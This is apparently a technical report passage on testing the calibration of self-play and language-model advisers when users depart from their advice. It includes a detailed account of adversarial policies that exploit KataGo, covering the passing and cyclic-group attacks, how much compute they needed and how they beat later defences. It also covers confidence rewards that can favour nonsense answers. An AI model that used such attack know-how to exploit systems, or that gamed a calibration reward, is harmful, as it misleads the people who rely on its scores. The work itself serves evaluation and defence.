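Testing the score only on people who followed the advice throughout can also mislead, because they aren't a random sample. Suppose an adviser gives the same score, 75%, to 100 hard positions and 100 easy ones. If everyone followed the advice, players would win 60% of the hard positions and 90% of the easy ones, so 75% is right on average. But suppose players follow it in only 40 of the hard positions and 80 of the easy ones. Those who follow it win 24 + 72 = 96 of 120 games, or 80%, so the adviser looks underconfident.

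The usual correction gives more weight to the kinds of cases in which people seldom follow. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) gives the formula for a single decision. If everyone took action a, the success rate among cases scored p would be

E[ 1(A = a) / P(A = a | X, p) × Y | score = p ]

Here A is the action taken, 1(A = a) is 1 if that action was a and 0 otherwise, X is the recorded facts about the case, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, each hard position where people followed the advice counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times, and each easy one counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted success rate is (24 × 2.5 + 72 × 1.25)/200 = 75%, which is the correct rate.

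Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, extend this to treatment over time. They stop following each person at the first departure from the treatment strategy, and weight those who remain by the inverse of their probability of having kept to it so far. In a simulation, a correct model looked miscalibrated when they checked it only on people who had kept to the strategy, and the weights removed the error. They also applied the method to models based on records of 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. The average predicted three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both figures were close to the reweighted outcomes.

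The weights are right only if the records include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and logs rarely include, for example, a player's tiredness. In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, the weighted estimates were less biased than the simple comparison in 58 of 64 cases where an assumption failed. In practice, it can be hard to know whether an assumption has failed. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reweighted patients as soon as they changed their use of statins or blood-pressure drugs, and could not determine whether the prediction model was miscalibrated or the weighting was wrong.

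The method also needs people who follow the advice for a long time. If someone has an 80% chance of taking the recommended action at each of 13 steps, the chance of taking it at all 13 is 0.8¹³, or about 5%. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of 25 had received the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, against 13 for all patients. One weighted estimate ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because the patients who had received no treatment were less ill to begin with. Anyone who reports a reweighted calibration curve should therefore also report how many people it is based on.

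### Correlated states and independent outcomes

All the states in one game share one result, so ten scored states from each of 50 games give 500 rows in the log but only 50 results. If the errors within a game have correlation ρ, then n rows with m per game carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rows. With ρ = 0.8, the 500 rows are equivalent to about 61 independent rows. The example avoided this problem by using one state per episode. A developer who wants to use every state can calculate standard errors by resampling whole episodes, or whole users if each user contributes many episodes.

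The outcomes must also come from outside the system. If a game stops and counts as a win when the adviser's score reaches 95%, the adviser is partly being checked against itself. Segan and colleagues showed how far a system's estimates can drift from independent ones. They gave one value function a typical data fault by letting the statistics it used include the results of the games it was learning to predict. Raising the amount of search from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations per move increased its estimate of its teams' chances from 75% to 83%, while estimates from separately trained models rose only from 64% to 67%. A version trained on an eighth of the data put its own teams' chances at 94%, compared with 61% from the separate models.

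Replacing the system's own score with another model's only partly solves the problem. The separate models that Segan and colleagues used as judges in their main comparison still overrated the rarest 1% of human teams by 4 points. Human experts didn't help much either. Nine highly ranked players agreed with the models no better than chance on pairs of machine-made teams, and they did no better than chance at picking the winners of real games above the lowest skill tier.

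### Randomise the advice or replay the states

Randomisation accounts for people's reasons for deviating, including unrecorded ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, while a human makes every final decision. A developer can adapt this to a sequence of decisions by hiding the advice at randomly chosen steps.

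Suppose users take the recommended action 80% of the time when they see it and 50% of the time when they don't. The next score is on average 0.02 above the eventual success rate after steps with visible advice, and 0.08 above it after steps with hidden advice. Because the advice was hidden at random, hiding it caused the extra 0.06. Dividing this by the 30 percentage points of extra deviations gives an added error of 0.20 per extra deviation. The comparison has to include every step in both sets, whether or not the user deviated, because users' reasons for deviating could bias a comparison limited to those who did.

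The division also assumes that seeing the advice matters only through the action taken at that step, which may be false. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, gave people advice in a dozen games of Diplomacy and found that reading it could help even players who did not follow it. If this happens, the 0.06 is still a fair estimate of the effect of hiding the advice, but the 0.20 is not a reliable estimate of the effect of deviating. Hiding good advice also makes users worse off.

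To find how much of a gap is estimation error and how much is continuation mismatch, the developer has the program play out the states that people reached, which measures V_self. Suppose the program wins 66% of its replays from the 50 states in the bottom group of the example. The estimation error is then 0.75 − 0.66 = 0.09, and the continuation mismatch is 0.66 − 0.46 = 0.20. Most of the gap comes from how people continue the game, so a more accurate network would leave most of it in place.

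Medical statisticians sometimes use the gap between predicted and actual outcomes to estimate the effect of a treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes a model that predicts how patients who received proton therapy would have done with ordinary radiotherapy. The average difference between those predictions and the patients' actual outcomes is the estimated effect of proton therapy. Similarly, when someone departs from a system's advice, the gap between its prediction and the outcome may be entirely due to continuation mismatch. Replays can show this in games, but medicine usually has no simulator good enough to do the same, and old records don't contain the results of tests that nobody ordered.

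### Rare teams in Heroes of the Storm

In the Connect Four and tic-tac-toe experiments, AlphaZero's errors were larger in states that were rare in training. The Heroes of the Storm study is good evidence that this pattern doesn't always hold, so a developer can't safely use rarity as a stand-in for error.

Before a match, two teams take turns banning 6 heroes and picking 10 from a pool of 90. Segan and colleagues trained a value function on about 1.9 million drafts by human players, rather than on self-play games, to predict the winner from the draft alone. It was right about 57% of the time. An AlphaZero-style search then looked for teams with a high predicted chance of winning, but no one played those teams in real matches.

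The search went far outside normal human play. Segan and colleagues counted a team as below their support floor if any three of its heroes had played together fewer than 25 times in 3.7 million training teams. About 63% of the search's teams were below the floor, compared with 5% of human teams.

They then checked the value function on 260,539 later games that it had not trained on. A simpler model first predicted each result from the map, the skill level and the strength of the individual heroes. Writing b for that prediction and p for the value function's, they fitted

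P(win) = σ( logit b + α + β (logit p − logit b) )

where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ turns the result back into a probability. The term in brackets is the value that the model claims for this particular combination of heroes. The calibration slope β is the share of the claimed value that shows up in real results. For example, if the simple model gives a team 50% and the value function gives it 60%, a slope of 0.9 (with α at zero) means that such teams really win about 59%.

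The slope was 0.92 for rare teams and 0.87 for common ones, a difference of one standard error. So the model exaggerated the value of combinations by about 10%, and no more for rare teams than for common ones. Results were similar with six other measures of rarity. They were also similar for models whose training data ended four months or a year before the later games began, when tested on teams that were rare in that data.

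If the model overrated every rare team by the same amount, α would absorb the error and the slope, β, would not change. There are some signs of such an error. Teams with a trio that had appeared only one to four times did about 1.8 points worse than expected, and in Quick Match, a mode without a draft, the model overrated rare teams by about 1 point. The ranked-game data put an upper limit of about 2 points on the extra overvaluation of rare teams as a whole, so any such error, though not zero, is small next to the gaps in the 1,000-episode example.

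### The winner's curse

The clearest error that Segan and colleagues found was that the model overestimated the value of some hero combinations, whether the teams were rare or common. Among the 10% of human teams for which the model predicted the most value from the combination of heroes, rare teams fell short of the prediction by 1.45 points and common teams by 1.44 points. The estimate for rare teams is imprecise (standard error 0.95), but the one for common teams is well established (standard error 0.23).

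This is a selection effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose 100 moves all have a true winning chance of 50%, and a program's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The ten highest estimates will average about 55%, because their errors happened to be positive, but those moves still win only 50% of the time. The program is therefore overconfident about the moves it would choose, even though its estimates are unbiased over all 100.

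An adviser makes this kind of selection at every step because it recommends the action with the highest estimate. A test on randomly chosen actions can therefore miss overconfidence in the recommended ones, even in familiar states where nobody has deviated. The remedy is to test the recommended actions separately, and to do the same for those among them with the largest estimated advantage. A person who deviates usually isn't choosing the action with the highest estimate, so the winner's curse alone would make scores more accurate after a deviation, and it can't explain scores that become less accurate.

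The size of the effect varies a good deal. In the models trained on older data, the shortfall for common teams was 0.7 points or zero. The search's own teams were also credited with far fewer points than the top 10% of human teams, about 2 against 10, and the fitted curve implies they were not overrated.

### What the value errors cost the search

Real games can't show how teams that nobody played would have done, so Segan and colleagues used a statistical model of the same games to build simulated worlds in which every possible team has a known true strength. When the search used these true values instead of its learned ones, its teams improved by 1.6 points on average. So the learned values led it to miss some good teams, although they did not make it systematically overestimate the teams it chose.

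Forbidding the search to go below the support floor made its teams 2.2 to 2.7 points worse in most of the simulated settings. The ban would improve the teams only if the model overrated rare teams by more than about 4.5 points, which is over twice the upper limit from real games. Training the search with the floor in place from the start reduced the loss from 2.6 points to 1.1. A developer who blocks unfamiliar states without first measuring the errors there may be giving up good options without any benefit.

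These results may not carry over to a self-play adviser. The value function had learned from nearly two million games among people of all skill levels, whereas a self-play system may never have been trained on what follows a typical human mistake. The rare teams were also only mildly unusual. In 70% of the search's teams below the floor, the rarest trio had appeared 10 to 24 times, and only one of the search's 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared. The model could evaluate such teams from what it had learned about pairs of heroes and the balance of roles. The rare teams in the real-game tests were also ones that people had chosen to play, perhaps for good reasons. In the simulated worlds, the statistical model's 90% intervals contained the true value for about 90% of human teams but for as few as 63% of the teams that the search chose.

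The system's familiarity with a state is also not enough, because the state may still be unfamiliar to the person. *Drafting for the Players* (Segan, Pysher and Lipson, 2026), a companion study, adds each player's history to the model. The model's calibration slope was 0.96 overall but 0.84 to 0.87 for players who had hardly ever used their hero.

### No direct test with real users

A literature search found no study that measures a self-play adviser's calibration before and after real users deviate from its advice. The closest work lacks parts of this test. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) includes a chess experiment with real people but assumes that they followed every recommendation exactly. Gu and colleagues let Diplomacy players ignore the advice, but studied whether the advice helped, not whether confidence scores were accurate. Their adviser, Cicero,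 had also learned partly from human games. The Leela chess project, Lc0 (2023), introduced a setting that adjusts the engine's estimates of wins, draws and losses to the players' ratings, but the announcement contains no calibration figures.

Part of the test would be easy to run with existing data. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (Gao, Zhang and Li, 2022) contains 98,525 professional games with win rates and recommended moves from KataGo, a Go program that uses AlphaZero's methods. One could count how often a player had departed from KataGo's choice before each position, group the positions by that count and compare KataGo's win rates with the game results. Most of these games are older than KataGo, so the results would reflect how professionals play without its advice. The gaps between win rates and results might be larger for amateurs who sometimes take advice, but measuring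 them would require a log of those amateurs' games.

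## Search for confident mistakes that ordinary tests miss

A log covers only the states that users happened to reach. Suppose the adviser estimates a 99% chance of winning in a certain kind of position where the true chance is 1%. If 10 of 10,000 logged cases are of this kind, they add at most about 0.001 to the expected calibration error, which is too little to notice. If such positions turn up once in 100,000 cases, a log of 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none.

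A developer can look for these positions by training an opponent to steer the system into them. The best-known system tested this way is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play and plays far better than any human.

### An opponent that learns to exploit one program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers needed to be able to run the network but did not need its parameters.

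The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, stones that human players would agree to remove as dead still count, so KataGo passed in positions that it had not won. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value output after its last move was always above 99.5%, but it won three of them, or 1.2%.

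The adversary's own network predicted that it would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. So a network can learn to score such positions accurately. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network did not learn this because its self-play games were so different from these.

They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The first adversary now lost every game, but the rule also forced KataGo to make harmful moves in some positions where it should have passed. A second round of training revealed a more serious weakness unrelated to passing.

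### Rings of stones

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo still rates the ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues checked that the ring itself was responsible. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without affecting the best moves or the fate of any group. Many KataGo versions evaluated the new position very differently.

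David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in a forum thread, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may have learned a simple rule in which neighbouring stones pass on their liberty counts. Wu guessed that such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, which would put little pressure on the network to replace it during training. That success rate would also explain why average test results look good.

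*Game analysis*, a page on the research project's website, follows one game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move (a visit is roughly equivalent to one of AlphaZero's simulations). The adversary opened badly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also have been happy with Black's position. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group that looked dead by normal standards. From move 74 it used this group to begin an encirclement, and over the next hundred moves KataGo's stones around the group joined into a ring.

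Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the right move. KataGo missed it and lost by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

In these games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. It can also swing sharply within a few moves. In another game on the same page, it was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The adversary captured the ring at move 273. A person taking KataGo's advice in such a game would have had no useful warning, even if they had followed every recommendation.

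### More search helps, but not enough

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at a little over 128 visits per move. They tested the second adversary against much larger amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

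At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, with standard errors of about 5 or 6 points, but they clearly show that the weakness persists even with a great deal of search.

More search helps in individual positions. An expert picked ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits KataGo found a winning move in eight. However, the adversary had learned to set traps that take longer to close when KataGo searched more. In five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move at a billion.

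### People can use the weakness too

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the KGS Go server. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program was far enough ahead to win anyway. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat anyone almost every time.

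Leela Zero, a different self-play program, shares KataGo's weakness. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero without having trained against it. The adversary is a poor player in general, and Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

### Defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions containing rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the hardened networks, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

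Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. Each time, they trained a new adversary against the defended network:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | 91% (gift attack) | 512 |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | 65% (cyclic attack) | 4,096 |
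| The same, with positions from both attacks added, May 2024 network | 56% (cyclic attack) | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% (cyclic attack) | 65,536 |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% (cyclic attack) | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, the adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's that should have died survives. KataGo's network had trained with this rule and even had an input that marked the moves the rule forbids.

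In each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary, and Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on, but new adversaries could beat it again with small changes to the ring's size or contents. The defence still made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

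Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether convolution causes the weakness. KataGo's usual network is convolutional, so it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The transformer also learned by self-play and had the same weakness, so they conclude that convolution is not the cause and suspect self-play.

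Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may work better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 of the adversary's recorded games, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The mean squared error on ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If the values run from −1 to +1, as AlphaZero's do, answering "even" every time would score 1, so the improved network was still not much use for predicting results in those positions. Their networks for full-size Go had also learned from human games rather than self-play, and earlier defences had likewise worked well against known attacks.

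All these attacks are on networks from 2024 or earlier. In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu reported that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, thanks to many more hand-made examples. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings, liberties and neighbouring fights combine in too many ways for examples to cover them all. The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no results for the cyclic attack.

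### An adversary seeks the worst state, but most users wander

These experiments show that KataGo had blind spots where its confidence was almost completely wrong, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The adversary played around a million training games to learn how to reach such positions, while a person who departs from the advice is usually trying to win and doesn't know where the network is weak.

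Some evidence suggests that aimless play seldom finds these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tried simple opponents that played random moves, kept to the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves, and none did well once KataGo had at least four visits. This is only weak evidence about calibration, because a confidence score near 100% is correct against opponents that bad.

The difficulty of copying the later attacks is more informative. *Positional adversarial training*, also on the project's website, reports that Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to reproduce one cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, and managed the gift attack only when KataGo played without search. If an expert who knows the method fails that often, other players are unlikely to find it by chance. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited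 either of the weaknesses they found. Some players may have come across one without recognising it.

Rare failures can become more frequent once the weakness behind them is public. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several top Go programs. A low failure rate in old logs is therefore reassuring for a medical adviser, where nobody gains from steering it into error, but much less so for an adviser whose users face opponents who can look up the method.

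Ordinary deviations can also add more to the average error than a severe blind spot. In the earlier example with 1,000 episodes, scores were 13 points too high in the 15% of episodes with one deviation. That adds about 0.02 to the average error, roughly twenty times as much as the ten badly misjudged cases at the start of this section. Passing an adversarial search is weak evidence that a system is free of such errors.

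A developer can test the same system with several kinds of deviation. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this for models that generate sequences of game moves. One attacker picks the legal move most likely to cause an illegal reply, another picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and a baseline plays at random. A developer testing an adviser could add deviations copied from real users. If only the first attacker finds large errors, ordinary users will probably encounter them rarely.

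The search can also take over the advised person's moves instead of the opponent's. It then can't use losing as its goal, because anyone can lose on purpose. It should look for the states with the largest gap

v(s) − z

where v(s) is the displayed chance of winning, and z is 1 if the program wins after taking over from state s and 0 if it loses. A blunder is of no interest to this search if the score falls as far as it should. To keep the results relevant to real users, the developer might allow at most two deviations per game and only moves that a human-imitating program such as Maia rates at 5% or more. Each state found then needs perhaps 100 fresh replays, since a search for large gaps will also pick up positions where the program was simply unlucky.

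### Choose the search effort and record the findings

The KataGo attacks give a rough idea of how much computing power such a search needs. The passing attack used 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into training the network it attacked, the gift attack 6% and the original cyclic attack 14%. The cyclic adversary was already winning 65% of its games at 4,096 visits after using 4.7%, and 94% after using 7.6%. A developer who expects determined opponents should therefore budget for several percent of the computing power used in training. Where nobody would gain from an attack, a less intensive search may be enough, and the money is better spent on finding out how often users meet the errors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks for varied situations that a system handles badly without having to train an adversary.

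An unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. In the nine-round experiment, three of the adversaries did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat, so those networks looked robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those networks. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. Several searches from different starting points are therefore safer than one long search. The gift attack, for example, came from restarting with an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings.

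The record should include failed searches and the effort spent on them, as well as enough detail for someone else to repeat a successful one. For KataGo's passing weakness, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Strongest KataGo network of 2022, no search |
| Attackers' access | Could run the network but not see its parameters |
| Effort | 20.4 GPU-days, 0.13% of KataGo's training |
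| Confidence score | Above 99.5% |
| Success rate | 1.2% of 250 games |
| Description | Passes while the opponent's dead stones still count |
| Effect of more search | Adversary wins 15% at 8 visits and almost nothing from 32 |
| Frequency in ordinary use | Unknown |

To fill in the last row, the developer needs to search a log of ordinary use with a program that recognises the dangerous states. For cyclic groups, the program would only have to find rings of one colour around stones of the other. If none of n independent games contains a ring, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in the 98,525 professional games of the PAGE dataset would put the rate among professionals below about 1 in 33,000. Amateurs may build rings more often, so the developer would need a separate log of their games. If rings turn up, the developer still has to compare the network's scores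 in those games with the results, because a network can misjudge some rings and get others right.

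## Check language-model agents whose confidence was trained on their own episodes

Self-play training fits KataGo's win rate to game results, but a reward for correct answers alone gives a language-model agent no incentive to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with such a reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but on six other sets of questions the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence got worse, from 0.40 to 0.46.

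Developers can also use a language-model agent's own practice episodes to reward its confidence. Anyone deploying the agent still has to check whether its confidence is reliable when a person chooses some of the steps.

### Confidence as a bet

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats stated confidence as a bet. The model answers a question and states a confidence c, then receives a reward of log(c) if the answer is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, the reward is −0.11 for a right answer and −2.30 for a wrong one. At 60%, the rewards are −0.51 and −0.92, so the model gives up some reward when it is right but loses much less when it is wrong.

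If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). This is positive when c is below p, zero when c equals p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probability. For p = 0.7, the expected reward is −0.61 at c = 0.7, compared with −0.69 at c = 0.5 and −0.76 at c = 0.9. In practice the best report matches the true probability only approximately, because the model reports a whole number from 0 to 10 and the reward cuts off values very close to 0 and 1.

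The derivation deals with one state at a time, but training maximises an average over the states that occur in training:

Σ d(s) [ p(s) log c(s) + (1 − p(s)) log(1 − c(s)) ]

Here d(s) is the share of training cases in state s. If d(s) is zero, c(s) has no effect on the total, whether it is 5% or 95%. The model's confidence in that state then depends on how it generalises from other states.

Confidence can also be wrong in rare states if the model can't tell them from common ones. Suppose an agent's own test requests lead to one kind of state 99% of the time, where its diagnosis is right in 90% of cases, and to another kind 1% of the time, where it is right in 50%. If it gives both the same confidence, the best value is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 90%. That value is perfectly calibrated in training, but it is about 40 points too high for a clinician whose choices always lead to the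 second kind of state.

### When the reward also trains the answers

In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model first generates an answer, and the reward then trains only its confidence, so accuracy stayed at 63%. If the same reward also trains the answers, it can favour wrong ones, as Damani and colleagues point out. For example, if a developer adds one point for a right answer, a nonsense answer with a confidence near zero scores about 0. A serious attempt with a 50% chance of being right scores an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a confidence penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. The nonsense answer scores better unless the serious attempt has at least a 65% chance of being right.

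Damani and colleagues therefore use the Brier score for the confidence part of the reward. For an answer given with confidence c, the total reward is 1 − (c − 1)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong. When c equals p, the actual chance of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

However, p² is nearly flat close to zero, so an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 more than nonsense. This seems to matter in practice. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the Brier-based reward to small agents that answer questions with a search tool. On one set of familiar questions, the smallest agent had an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.53 for an agent trained only to be right, but its accuracy was 22% instead of 43%. It was well calibrated largely because it failed predictably, so a developer who reports only the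 ECE could make a much worse agent look better.

Their own version of the reward gives at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one. It kept accuracy at 45.5%, with an ECE of 0.30. Setting the slope to zero, as before, shows that this reward favours honest confidence only if its confidence terms for right and wrong answers have equal weight.

### LA-CDM, a diagnostic agent

LA-CDM, presented in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), extends the bet to a sequence of decisions. The researchers built it from the hospital records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) or pancreatitis.

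The agent starts with the patient's history. One part of it names the most likely disease and a confidence from 0 to 10. A second part reads this and either requests one of twelve tests or gives a final diagnosis. If it requests a test, the result joins the patient's file and the cycle repeats. Training alternates between three goals:

- Supervised learning teaches the first part to name the recorded diagnosis from whatever results the agent has so far.
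- The logarithmic reward trains its confidence in that diagnosis.
- A further reward trains the second part to reach a correct final diagnosis with cheap tests.

LA-CDM is therefore only partly self-trained. It learned which tests to request from its own practice episodes, without copying doctors' test sequences, but the supervised step showed it the right diagnoses. No clinician used it in the study.

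The agent's practice episodes also depended on which tests the patients' doctors had ordered. When it requested a test they had not ordered, it was told the result was unavailable. That reply may be a clue to the diagnosis, because doctors tend to skip tests for diseases they don't suspect. The agent would lose this clue in a hospital where its user can order any test.

Training raised the share of correct hypotheses from 75.7% to 81.9% and cut their ECE from 0.069 to 0.037. The average cost of tests fell from $1,522 to $1,296 per patient. The calibration result is good, but the test set was small, with about 240 patients. If each patient contributed one score and the scores fell evenly into three bins, a perfectly calibrated agent that was right 80% of the time would still have an ECE of about 0.036 by chance. An ECE of 0.037 is therefore about as low as this test set could be expected to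 show, but the paper gives no uncertainty interval for the improvement, some of which may be luck.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues measured the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) in states that its own test requests had produced. For suspected appendicitis, it chose a CT scan in 85.1% of cases. The ECE is therefore weak evidence of how reliable its confidence is when a doctor starts with blood tests and an ultrasound instead. The agent can also make bad individual errors even when its average error is low. In one example from the paper, it quickly became confident of the wrong disease in a patient with cholecystitis and requested tests that didn't exist.

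LA-CDM is easier to check than a Go program because its confidence refers to the current hypothesis, which is already right or wrong, and not to the result of later decisions. Changing who makes those decisions therefore can't create a continuation mismatch, so any gap that appears after a deviation is an estimation error.

Newer diagnostic agents have more options, but the same gap in the evidence remains. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on published cases of rare disease. The agent could choose among 42 tests and eight specialist departments, or defer to a human. The main results are the agent's diagnostic accuracy (37.1% on 2,500 cases) and how much of the available evidence it collected. Physicians rated 200 of its successful consultations afterwards, but they did not choose any of the tests.

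### The missing experiment with clinicians

The missing experiment would compare an agent's confidence with its accuracy when clinicians order other tests. Each patient's file would go through three groups:

| Group | Who chooses the tests | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests | The agent | Repeats the usual evaluation |
| Clinician's tests | A clinician who sees the agent's recommendation and may order something else | Produces realistic deviations |
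| Random tests | A computer, which avoids the recommended test | Produces unfamiliar states without a clinician's judgement |

In every group, the agent states its hypothesis and confidence after three tests. The number of tests is the same for all groups because extra results usually make a diagnosis easier. A hypothesis is correct if it matches the recorded diagnosis, and the main measure is average confidence minus the share of correct hypotheses. The analysis should also split the clinicians' cases by number of deviations, as with the log of 1,000 episodes.

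Suppose the agent is right in 80% of cases with its own tests and 70% with the clinicians' tests, while its average confidence stays the same. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.10² ≈ 290 cases

Cases handled by the same clinician are correlated, like states from the same game. With 20 cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.05, the number of cases needed roughly doubles, to about 570. Thirty clinicians with 20 patients each would be enough, but LA-CDM's developers would have to hold back 600 patients from training instead of 240. If clinicians departed from the advice so rarely that the difference was only 5 points, the study would need roughly four times as many cases.

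The study should also report how often clinicians asked for a test that isn't in the file. A silent trial on new patients would avoid these gaps. The agent would read each result as it arrived and record its hypothesis and confidence without showing them to anyone, so the trial would pose no risk to the patients. It couldn't test how clinicians respond to advice, but it would show whether the agent's confidence is right after tests that clinicians chose.

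We predict that the agent will be overconfident in the clinicians' group and more so in the random group, but this could well be wrong. LA-CDM's language model had an ECE of only 0.069 before any training on these episodes, so much of its calibration may come from general medical knowledge that still applies after a deviation. Clinicians may also pick more informative tests than the agent does, which could make its confidence too low.

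### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The table compares ECEs on questions like those used in training with ECEs on unfamiliar questions, which gives some idea of how far trained confidence carries over. The agents without confidence training are untrained models, except in the Xuan rows, where they had been trained only to answer correctly.

| Study | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | ECE on unfamiliar questions without confidence training | With it |
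|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.02 | Medical exams | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.02 | Common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Damani and colleagues | 0.03 | Average of six sets | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Xuan and colleagues, 3-billion-parameter agent | 0.30 | Short factual questions | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Xuan and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter agent | 0.24 | Short factual questions | 0.44 | 0.15 |

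Confidence training usually helped on unfamiliar questions, but in the first three rows the error on them was still five to thirteen times as large as on familiar ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a low ECE in training will stay low on unfamiliar questions.

The results from Xuan and colleagues seem to show the opposite, since their agents were better calibrated on the unfamiliar questions. This is probably because right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart on those questions. Even agents without confidence training were better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones on that set. The agents also used the same search tool and the same copy of Wikipedia throughout, and they chose every search themselves, without anyone interfering with their steps.

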